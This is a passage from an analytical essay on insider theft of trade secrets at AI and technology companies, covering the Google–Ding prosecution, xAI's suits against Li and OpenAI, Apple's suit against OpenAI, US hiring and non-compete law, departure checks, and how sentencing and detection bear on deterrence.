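The most promising hiring check in either case may have been for Company 3 to ask Google why Samaneh had left. She presumably joined Company 3 after Google had cut off her access, so a frank answer would have revealed that Google suspected her of moving files. But many American employers confirm only a former employee's dates and job title, because they fear a defamation suit. Google's suspicion was also unproven at the time, and if employers routinely shared such suspicions, some innocent engineers would lose job offers.

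Later checks on devices could also have worked. Particularly after a warning from Google, Company 2 and Company 3 could each have searched their machines for files marked as Google's, which should not have been there. They had some reason to look, because a company that ends up with a competitor's secrets may itself be sued.

### What the law lets employers ask

Two main federal laws limit employers' ability to hire only American citizens, as some people urged after Alfozan's arrest. One is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with at least 15 staff to reject, dismiss or otherwise treat people worse because of their national origin, meaning the country they or their ancestors came from. A company cannot lawfully refuse Saudi or Iranian applicants as a group, even if it sincerely believes that their governments are more likely to pressure them.

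Citizenship is legally distinct from national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Texas company that had refused to hire a Mexican citizen but employed many Americans of Mexican descent. It held that Title VII does not forbid employers to prefer citizens unless the preference has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

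In 1986, Congress amended the Immigration and Nationality Act so that employers with more than three staff generally cannot refuse to hire, or dismiss, certain "protected individuals" because of their citizenship status. These include American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Permanent residents usually become eligible for citizenship after five years, and can lose the protection if they do not apply within six months of becoming eligible. Alfozan had held permanent residence since 2020, so he was almost certainly still protected when OpenAI hired him in July 2025. In that case, turning him down for not being a citizen would have been illegal.

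The 1986 rule does not protect people on temporary work visas. They may still be able to sue under section 1981, a civil-rights law dating from just after the Civil War, because federal courts in California have allowed noncitizens to use it against private employers. The 1986 rule also lets an employer prefer a citizen when two candidates are equally qualified. This does not allow a citizens-only policy, because the company would first have to consider both candidates fairly.

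Both laws make exceptions for national security, but a company cannot invoke them just because it considers its work sensitive. Title VII allows an employer to reject someone who fails a security requirement that a statute or presidential order imposes on the job. The 1986 rule allows discrimination by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An AI company could therefore reserve some posts on a classified defence contract for citizens, but the ordinary rules would still apply to engineers working on its commercial chatbot.

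Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence first. The rule can justify asking about citizenship and keeping some staff away from some material. But it exempts permanent residents, so it would not have limited what OpenAI showed Alfozan. Whether it applied to any of the three engineers in the Google case is unclear, because the US Attorney's announcement does not give their citizenship or immigration status.

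Enforcement varies with the administration. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, alleging that it refused to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs and wrongly cited export rules as the reason. The department dropped the case in 2025. Applicants and employees can also sue, so a company that relied on a friendly administration would still be taking a risk.

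Employers have more freedom to ask about conduct. A company can ask everyone whether they have a second job, a stake in a competitor, or an offer from a foreign government, and can repeat the questions each year. It should ask an American engineer with an offer from Riyadh the same questions as a Saudi engineer with one. If it questions only staff from certain countries, or finds the same answer more alarming when they give it, it is discriminating by national origin.

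### What nationality would add

Suppose the law did allow a company to hire only citizens, and foreign staff really were more likely to steal. In a made-up example, a company has 10,000 employees, half of them foreign, and eight of the foreign employees and two of the Americans will abuse their access. The foreign staff are four times as risky, but 4,992 of the 5,000 are still honest.

If the company replaced all 5,000 foreign staff with Americans as honest as those it already employs, it would expect two offenders among the replacements, and the expected total would fall from ten to four. It would have turned away about 830 honest people for each offender it avoided, and it would still be about 98% likely to have at least one. A single thief can give away secrets such as model weights for good, so the policy would do very little to protect them. If foreign staff were no more dishonest than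 Americans, it would not reduce the expected number of offenders.

A narrower test does better in a similar calculation. Suppose investigators checked for undeclared outside jobs, unusual transfers and searches for rooms an employee has no reason to enter, and that these checks flagged 200 people, five of them offenders. One in 40 of those flagged would be guilty, compared with one in 625 of the foreign staff, and investigators could look closely at 200 people without dismissing any of them. The checks would miss the other five offenders, some of whom might be photographing a screen, like the couple in the Google case.

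## Whether leaving with files is a betrayal: engineers who leave for a rival

Many of the engineers accused of taking files from AI companies were leaving for a competitor. Their former employer usually makes the accusation, in a civil suit. It can choose whom to sue and when, and can make claims "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something it suspects but cannot yet show.

Leaving for a rival is lawful, but copying confidential files on the way out often is not, and an engineer may do both in the same week. A former employer has reasons to treat the two as the same. One of the strongest is that California law voids most non-compete agreements, so an employer that wants to keep an engineer from joining a rival may accuse them of taking trade secrets instead.

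### Why California employers sue over files

In much of the United States, an employer can ask an engineer to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for a set period after leaving. California does not enforce these agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions mostly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions. Since 2024, the state has prohibited employers from even including a non-compete clause in an ordinary employment contract.

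California's courts have also rejected the theory of "inevitable disclosure". Under that theory, a judge can bar someone from a similar job at a rival, even if they took no files, because they could not avoid using their old employer's secrets there.

An employer can pay a departing engineer to stay at home during a notice period, an arrangement called garden leave. Once the job ends, though, the engineer may start work for a rival the next day. The old employer's main legal recourse is then a claim about what the engineer took, disclosed or used.

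New York courts, unlike California's, can enforce non-compete agreements if they are reasonable. In October 2025 the data-analysis company Palantir sued former employees there who had left to build Percepta, an AI start-up. Palantir accused them of taking confidential documents, but it also relied on their non-compete agreements. In California, it would have had to rely much more heavily on the claim about the documents.

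The ban gives companies a good reason to search the logs of people who leave, so they probably discover a larger share of the copying that happens at departure than of the copying by staff who stay. But it also tempts companies to describe a departure they could not prevent as a theft.

### The engineer who sold his shares

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok, the company's main model, and had access to components across all of its technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). The agreement he signed on his first day said the job created "a relationship of confidence and trust". He promised to return all confidential material when he left and to delete any copies on his own devices.

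In the summer of 2025 xAI helped him sell some of his shares. He received more than $4.7 million on 23 July and another $2.2 million on 25 July. xAI says it agreed to the second sale, which he had asked for, because it valued his work and wanted to keep him.

No court has tested xAI's account at trial. The company says that on 25 July, the day the second payment arrived, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. By its account, he resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.

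On 1 August, his last day, Li signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them. xAI says it relied on this certificate and let him leave without checking further. The certificate's terms were stronger than the assurance Google accepted from Ding, because they gave xAI a right to inspect Li's personal systems, but xAI does not describe using that right before he left.

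xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. The detection lag was 17 days, compared with about 19 months at Google, and xAI needed no tip from an outsider. It also acted before Li was due to start at OpenAI. This is one of the better results for monitoring in any of the cases. Even so, the software had not stopped the upload, and nobody seems to have checked Li's recent transfers in the four days between his resignation and his departure.

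xAI demanded the files back the same day. Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and met the company's representatives on 14 and 15 August. According to xAI, he admitted at these meetings, and in a handwritten statement, that he had intentionally taken its files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he authorised investigators to copy his devices and accounts. xAI says that he left out the password for the most important account, which he had changed on the day of the demand, and that his lawyer then said he did not remember it. The company sued him on 28 August for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud and breaking California's computer-access law.

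In early September Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order, which barred Li from generative-AI work at OpenAI while xAI tried to secure its files. Such an order applies only until a court can hear both sides properly, so it did not settle whether he had stolen anything. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. By October the FBI was investigating him, which made the civil suit harder to defend. The lawyer Sarah Tishler explained, in remarks that Beck Reed Riden reproduced, that his answers to xAI could help prosecutors, but if he refused to answer, xAI could ask the court to hold his silence against him.

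In June 2026 xAI was still suing Li, who had denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No trial or criminal charge is known. His denial does not necessarily contradict the admission that xAI describes, because a person can admit copying files and still dispute that they were trade secrets or that he meant to use them.

xAI had just helped Li turn about $7 million of shares into cash, which may have weakened his tie to the company. He may equally have sold because he had already decided to go, in which case the sale was a warning sign and not a cause. A company could reasonably look at the recent downloads of anyone with such broad access who asks for a second large sale within weeks, although most people who sell shares are only buying a house.

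### Eight departures and one defendant

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" designed to obtain xAI's secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit (2)* (2025). The suit focused on Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture.

The accusations against the eight varied, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI said that one engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account, and that another had copied files, including a recording of Elon Musk discussing products and contracts at a meeting. Two people had admitted keeping work chats on their own devices after they left. Another had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not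 accuse two others of taking anything.

xAI's most suggestive allegation was that a recruiter had told Li over Signal, an encrypted messaging service, about a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location, and that Li uploaded the source code the next day. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) replied that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits. It also pointed out that xAI itself said the code had gone to Li's personal account, not to OpenAI. xAI accepted in its complaint that Fraiture had deleted the code while he was still on garden leave, before he started his new job.

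Judge Lin, who was also handling the case against Li, dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. She accepted for the purpose of the ruling that several employees had taken confidential information at around the same time, and that two of them had exchanged encrypted messages with the same recruiter. She wrote that these facts alone did not support a plausible inference that OpenAI had encouraged them. She added that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", but OpenAI was the only defendant.

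Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. The company asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused, saying it should have looked into the facts before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

The new version dealt mainly with a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, because OpenAI had fallen behind in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good answers. OpenAI had already denied that the presentation took place, and Lin did not need to settle that dispute at this stage.

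On 15 June 2026 she dismissed the suit again, this time with prejudice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she found xAI was treating "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking candidates about their past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets. The complaint did not show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might be revealing something confidential.

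### Why hiring someone is not stealing

The old company might win against the new employer by showing that it encouraged the theft, or accepted the files with reason to know where they came from. It might instead show that the engineer used the secret in the new job, because a company can be responsible for what its staff do at work even when their managers don't know about it. That last argument could not apply to Li, who never worked at OpenAI. xAI had no facts to show that the people who did join OpenAI had used its secrets there.

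Lin also gave a practical reason for the rule. If a company were liable merely for hiring someone who had improperly kept files, it would risk a lawsuit with every recruit from a competitor. It could protect itself only by hiring fewer of them or by searching their personal devices. In California, such liability would also undo much of the effect of the ban on non-competes, since rivals would be afraid to hire one another's engineers.

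Under this rule, a court might dismiss a suit even when the company has secretly used its rival's methods. Evidence of that use is usually in the company's own code and messages, which the rival cannot demand to see until its suit survives a motion to dismiss. xAI could search its own logs and some of Li's devices, but not OpenAI's systems.

Once a new employer has been warned that a hire may have brought a rival's files, it can no longer say that it had no reason to know. In September 2025 Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued a competitor, Mercor, and a former employee who had gone there, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents. Mercor's co-founder said the man had old files in a personal Google Drive, that Mercor had never opened them, and that it had offered to have him destroy them. The offer was sensible, but a former employer may hesitate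 to accept one like it, because deleting the files could also destroy evidence of who had read them.

### The laptop Apple did not get back

Apple's suit against OpenAI concerns consumer devices, not AI models. OpenAI is developing hardware that may compete with the iPhone, and the disputed secrets cover product designs, manufacturing, testing and suppliers. The case therefore reveals little about how well anyone guards model weights, but it shows how access can continue after a job ends.

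On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees who had joined OpenAI. One of them, Chang Liu, had worked at Apple as an engineer for eight years before moving to OpenAI that January. Apple says that he never returned at least one work laptop and did not respond to requests for an exit interview. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he then allegedly discovered that a software bug still let him into Apple's file storage. He told a friend at Apple about it in a message that began "LOL".

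Apple accuses him of downloading dozens of files while he worked for OpenAI. One collection ran to more than 1,000 pages, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. The friend, Alyssa Peng, allegedly let him use her work computer to reach Apple's network. He allegedly told her which confidential material to study before she applied to OpenAI. She joined the company in April, and Apple has not sued her.

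The other man, Tang Tan, used to run product design for the iPhone and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he asked job candidates about unreleased Apple products by their code names and told some to bring prototypes and components to their interviews. According to Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*, one candidate wrote that he was "surprised people have brought" such things. Apple also says that recruits received a checklist to help them avoid the attention of Apple's security staff when they left.

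Apple may have a better case against OpenAI than xAI did because of the claims about Tan. Lin thought it normal for an interviewer to ask what a candidate had worked on, but asking the candidate to bring the actual parts is different. If a senior OpenAI executive did that while recruiting for the company, Apple would not have to guess whether OpenAI had encouraged anyone. Apple also has messages from devices it owned, whereas xAI had to rely heavily on timing.

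OpenAI denies stealing anything. In a reply filed on 31 August, it called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*. OpenAI said that Apple encourages employees to work through personal iCloud accounts, so people who leave cannot easily separate their own files from the company's. It also criticised Apple for escorting people out as soon as they resign, which gives them no time to return equipment or hand over their work.

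Liu said that if he opened any documents after leaving, it was to help former colleagues, who kept contacting him with questions. Tan said he had returned his prototypes and kept only non-confidential material, including a checklist for departing employees.

OpenAI's account could explain much of this, because someone whose employer told them to use a personal account for work will leave with files in it without having decided to take anything. It is less convincing about files that a person downloads months after leaving a company. Former colleagues who needed a document could have asked someone still at Apple to open it. But Apple has to explain why a former engineer's laptop could still reach its network, because a company that knows a machine is missing can block it without the engineer's cooperation.

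By August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents sooner than usual and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*).

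At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information. He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device and file store that might hold it, calling that a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400, as Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported.

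OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. It will also have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). The promise barely restricts OpenAI if, as it says, it has no use for Apple's secrets, so agreeing was not an admission. The copies may matter more, since they preserve evidence that someone could otherwise delete. Davila has not ruled on whether Apple's accusations are true, and the parties have been planning for a trial in July 2027.

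### OpenAI's own missing files

A few hours before that hearing, OpenAI accused one of Apple's employees of much the same thing. The man had left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later. OpenAI says he sent more than 100 confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June 2026, his last day. The files allegedly included images of the device, engineering data and supplier information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). OpenAI also believes he presented its product plans to senior Apple managers.

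Apple denies having the files. It says that OpenAI first raised the matter on 9 October, that Apple's own search had found nothing by the 12th, and that OpenAI went to court without answering a request for more detail. Apple's lawyers added that the personal phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the one the employee used for work at Apple (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026)). A three-day search is too short to rule much out, particularly if the files went to accounts Apple does not control.

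The two companies had swapped arguments. In the xAI case, OpenAI had insisted that a recruit's files were not its responsibility unless they reached its systems, and Apple was now making a similar point about its own recruit. Apple had complained that OpenAI ignored a warning Apple sent in February, and OpenAI now said it could get no assurance from Apple.

If the accusation is true, it reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring. The company says it learned of the transfers from a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit. Apple sued 38 days after the employee left, and OpenAI told Apple of its suspicions three months later. OpenAI therefore discovered the transfers between five weeks and a little over four months after the employee left, and without the lawsuit it might never have looked. Its hardware team may work under different controls from the people who train its models, so the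 delay is only indirect evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice the loss of a model.

### What a check at departure could find

When an employee resigns, a company looking for stolen files can check that person's transfers over the past few months instead of everyone's. If xAI had searched Li's transfers when he resigned, it would have needed to go back only three days, but Google would have had to go back much further for Ding's.

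These examples suggest that escorting people out quickly is less useful than checking what they have already copied. It stops copying after a resignation, but an engineer who plans to take files can copy them before resigning. If employees know that they will lose access at once, even honest ones may save what they think they need before giving notice. A company might recover more by allowing a few days for the handover while it checks past transfers and collects its devices, though it would have to restrict the person's access in the meantime.

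The check cannot find photographs taken with a private phone, and it comes too late if the employee hides a new job, as Ding did with his at Rongshu. Apple alleges that Tan coached recruits not to disclose that they were going to OpenAI, so they could stay at Apple as long as possible.

### Betrayal, bad housekeeping and rivalry

Having a former employer's files is weak evidence of betrayal, since people accumulate documents through normal work. Hiding the copies, lying about them on the way out, or going back for more after leaving is much stronger evidence. The table applies this standard to the main disputes and separates what each side alleges, what the accused accept, and what a judge has decided.

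| Dispute | Alleged | Accepted by the accused | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and Li | Copying, concealment and a false certificate | By xAI's account, that he took files and hid it; he denies wrongdoing | Nothing final |
| xAI and OpenAI | Recruiting staff in order to obtain secrets | That it recruited them; it denies obtaining secrets | Dismissed with prejudice |
| Apple and OpenAI | Downloads after leaving; requests for parts at interviews | Liu says any access was to help colleagues; Tan says he kept nothing confidential | Nothing final; OpenAI agreed to limits |
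| OpenAI and its former employee | More than 100 files sent to personal accounts | Nothing; Apple says it found no files | Nothing |

Li's case is the best evidence of broken trust, if xAI describes his admission accurately. The dismissal of the suit against OpenAI doesn't help him.

The accusations against Liu point to both a broken promise and careless security. Keeping a laptop can be an oversight, and Apple made the alleged downloads possible by failing to cut off the laptop's access. Downloading files for months after joining a rival would be hard to explain as carelessness, but Liu has offered an innocent reason, and no court has yet checked it against the logs. OpenAI's claim about its own former employee is too new to judge. OpenAI made it hours before a hearing that was going to be difficult for the company, which is a reason for caution, although an accusation made for tactical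 reasons can still be true.

Rivalry best explains xAI's decision to sue OpenAI on such thin evidence. Musk co-founded OpenAI and has fought it in court over other matters, including a $150 billion suit over its move away from its non-profit origins, which a jury rejected four weeks before Lin's final ruling. OpenAI describes the trade-secret case as part of a campaign of harassment. A defendant would be expected to say that, but xAI's inability to name a single secret that OpenAI had used makes it easier to believe. Apple also has a commercial reason to sue, having lost about 400 employees to OpenAI, but that does not make its messages and download records less relevant.

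Apple suspects Liu, Tan and 11 others, about one in 30 of the people who left it for OpenAI. The true share could be lower, because some of the 13 may have done nothing worse than keep old files in a personal account, or higher, because Apple can see only what happened on its own systems. If the figure is even roughly right, the risk from each person who leaves for a competitor is much higher than the one in a thousand used for employees in earlier examples. If each had a 3% chance of taking something, a company that lost 100 engineers to rivals would have about a 95% chance that at least one of them did.

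## Whether punishment follows: the outcome of the Google case

Linwei Ding is the only insider in these cases whom a court has sentenced. His prosecution is therefore the best test so far of the trusted-insider argument's fifth premise, that a discovered breach is punished reliably and severely enough to deter others. The government had a strong case because Google cooperated, its logs recorded the uploads, and the defence did not deny the copying.

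In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Prosecutors had charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. The maximum prison terms added up to 175 years, though federal judges very rarely impose maximum terms consecutively. Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose office brought the case, said the verdict showed that such theft "will not go unpunished", according to Bloomberg Government. Judge Vince Chhabria did not consider Ding a flight risk and let him stay free until sentencing, although Ding had been due to take a one-way flight to Beijing the day after the FBI searched his home in 2024.

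### Why the espionage verdicts fell

Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges long before the jury heard them. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. Two months later, Law360 reported, he called it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself.

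Chhabria still allowed the charges to go to trial. Ding had argued that he could not be guilty of economic espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, and because he had never disclosed the secrets. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria rejected both arguments. Under his reading of the law, an engineer who steals on his own initiative to help the Chinese government can be guilty even if no one in that government knows of him. Prosecutors did have to prove what Ding intended or knew, and their evidence of this came from the autumn of 2023.

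Ding had told investors that China's national policies prioritised AI. Late that year he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, and wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network (2026). Prosecutors also cited his boasts in November about his relationships with bodies the Chinese government controlled.

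The dates made economic espionage difficult to prove. A person commits it only if, at the time of the theft, they intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. The jury convicted Ding of thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but he approached Chinese officials at least five months after the last one. Prosecutors tried to overcome this problem in two ways.

One of the prosecutors' arguments was that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government all along. At a hearing in June 2026, the prosecutor Casey Boome said a reasonable jury could find that he had conceived the plan "even as far back as May 2022". Chhabria had already called that kind of inference "too great a leap", and he now told prosecutors that they had never linked Ding's later intentions to his earlier uploads, according to Courthouse News. Ding may have had a state customer in mind when he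 first copied the files, but he may also have wanted a better job. He was negotiating for one with a private start-up in the month of his first uploads.

The other was to treat Ding's download of the files to his own laptop in December 2023 as a further theft, since by then he had applied to the Shanghai programme. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same files twice, and said prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said they could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial. The statute also covers transmitting secrets, so sending the files to a state body that December might have been a separate offence, but prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent them to anyone.

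On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding might not have been acquitted if he had formed this intent before the thefts, because a government that buys a useful computer benefits from it whatever the seller's motive.

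The defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent. Chhabria's ruling removed the counts with the heaviest penalties less than two weeks before the sentencing.

### A year minus a day

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put the fine at $25,000. The prison term was about a tenth of the maximum for a single count of theft.

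MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reported that the defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. Federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, recommend longer terms for theft when the thief caused or intended a larger loss. Ding's lawyers said Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show he had intended any, which in their view put the recommended range at zero to six months. They cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going.

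Chhabria went beyond that range, and the restitution order suggests he accepted that there was some actual loss, since restitution compensates a victim. The restitution was still small compared with what was at stake. Rongshu, the Chinese start-up that hired Ding while he was at Google, had offered him about $14,800 a month, so the restitution equals roughly 13 months of that salary.

The sentence may have been deliberately set a day short of a year. For noncitizens like Ding, a theft conviction with a prison term of at least a year has much harsher consequences under US immigration law, including a far greater risk of deportation. But federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only on terms longer than a year, so a sentence two days longer might have let Ding out about seven weeks sooner.

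Basing punishment on loss is awkward in insider cases. If a company discovers a theft before anyone has used the files, the actual loss is small and the thief may get a lighter sentence. Ding's poor business skills also helped him, because his sentence reflects what he did with Google's designs much more than what a competent rival could have done with them.

The first known uploads took place on 21 May 2022, and the sentence came four years and three months later. Google took about 19 months to discover the theft, but the indictment followed within two months of the discovery. The verdict came nearly 23 months after the indictment, and the sentence another seven months after that. The court moved the sentencing from July to August and then to September while the two sides argued over the espionage counts. Most of the delay after discovery therefore came from the courts, and little from Google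 or the FBI.

Ding is appealing against his theft convictions, so they could still be overturned. Prosecutors can also appeal against his acquittal on the espionage counts, though they are not known to have done so. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* called the standard for such an appeal demanding. It may be less demanding than the article suggests, because an appeals court would examine the evidence afresh, in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

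### Sanctions on the investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The act requires sanctions on certain foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government can impose them without a jury and without proving that the theft was for a foreign government, the point on which the prosecution had failed two months earlier.

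According to China Money Network, the five are Ding's company, Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, the investment programme he had applied to; two MiraclePlus funds, set up in 2020 and 2022; and a partnership that the 2020 fund owns. Rongshu is not on the list, although Ding was uploading Google's files while he was its chief technology officer.

The sanctions bar Americans from investing in these entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, but they do not freeze assets. They probably have little effect on Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees in late 2023, but they could hurt an investment firm that wants American money. Other Chinese investors may now ask more questions when an engineer from an American company offers to rebuild his employer's systems. An engineer who is thinking of taking files has less reason to care about the sanctions, unless the people who might have paid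 for the files lose interest.

### How the sentence compares

American courts have punished similar thefts unevenly. Anthony Levandowski, who helped lead Google's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from the company. He had left to form a company that Uber later bought, according to Mealey's *Prosecutors, Former Google Engineer Differ On Sentencing In Trade Secret Suit* (2020). Prosecutors asked for 27 months, and he argued that prison during the coronavirus pandemic could be a "death sentence", according to Bloomberg's *Former Google engineer argues prison term is a 'death sentence'*. In August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months but let him delay serving the sentence until the pandemic eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

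Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a company in southern California, got a much longer term for stealing technology for detecting missile launches and helping American fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution and a $100,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures* dates the announcement to November 2025.

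At the other extreme, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced in June 2026 to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

| Offender | Year of sentence | Material | How the conviction came about | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | 2020 | Self-driving car technology | Guilty plea | 18 months; pardoned before serving any of it |
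| Gong | 2025 | Missile detection and aircraft defence | Guilty plea | 46 months |
| Israeli citizen in Arizona | 2026 | Semiconductor designs | Guilty plea | Time already served |
| Ding | 2026 | AI chips and data centres | Trial | One year minus one day; appeal under way |

Federal defendants who plead guilty usually get a shorter sentence than those who go to trial and lose. Ding went to trial on seven thefts and still got a shorter sentence than Levandowski or Gong. Gong probably got a longer sentence because his employer developed the technology for the US government to use against missiles. These are only four cases, chosen because they involve engineers and valuable technology, so they do not establish a usual sentence. But an engineer who looked them up would find it hard to predict the punishment.

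The outcomes of espionage charges are even harder to predict. In 2024 Maxine Chesney, a judge in the same federal district as Chhabria, acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker that prosecutors had indicted in 2018, the Daily Journal reported. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. That case concerned the chemical company DuPont's method of making a white pigment. Such charges sometimes succeed. Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold the same DuPont technology to Chinese state-owned companies, received a 15-year prison sentence in 2014.

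### Getting caught and doing time

Whether a year in prison deters anyone depends partly on how likely a thief thinks it is. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, modelled a would-be offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. In the simplest version, a person who stands to gain G, and who would lose C if caught and punished, refrains when

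p × C > G

where p is the probability of being caught and punished. If stolen files would bring an engineer $500,000, and getting caught would cost them $2 million in lost pay, legal fees and time in prison, the theft stops being worthwhile once p is above 25%. If p is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed $10 million, which is more than most engineers have to lose.

In this formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, but real offenders do not seem to respond equally to the two. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), found much more consistent evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. Nagin separated the chance of getting caught from the chance of going to prison afterwards, because the evidence mainly supports a deterrent effect for the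 chance of getting caught.

Some of the best evidence comes from Buenos Aires, where the government posted police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions after a terrorist bombing in 1994. The guards' locations had nothing to do with where car thieves worked, so this was close to an experiment. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, and hardly at all one or two blocks away.

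Longer sentences can deter some crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, estimated that the law reduced felony arrests in that group by 17% to 20%. This is a modest reduction for such a large increase in punishment.

Neither study involved well-paid engineers, who may plan further ahead than car thieves and know more about the penalties. If so, a long prison sentence would deter them more. But they may also know more about what their employer can see, and so be better at judging when they are unlikely to be caught.

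Ding would have learned from experience that the risk was low. He uploaded hundreds of files in 2022 and nothing happened, so he had growing reason to think nobody was watching. When an investigator called about a different upload in December 2023, Ding signed a statement and kept his job. A ten-year sentence in some earlier case might have worried him in May 2022, but by the following spring he was probably influenced more by not having been caught.

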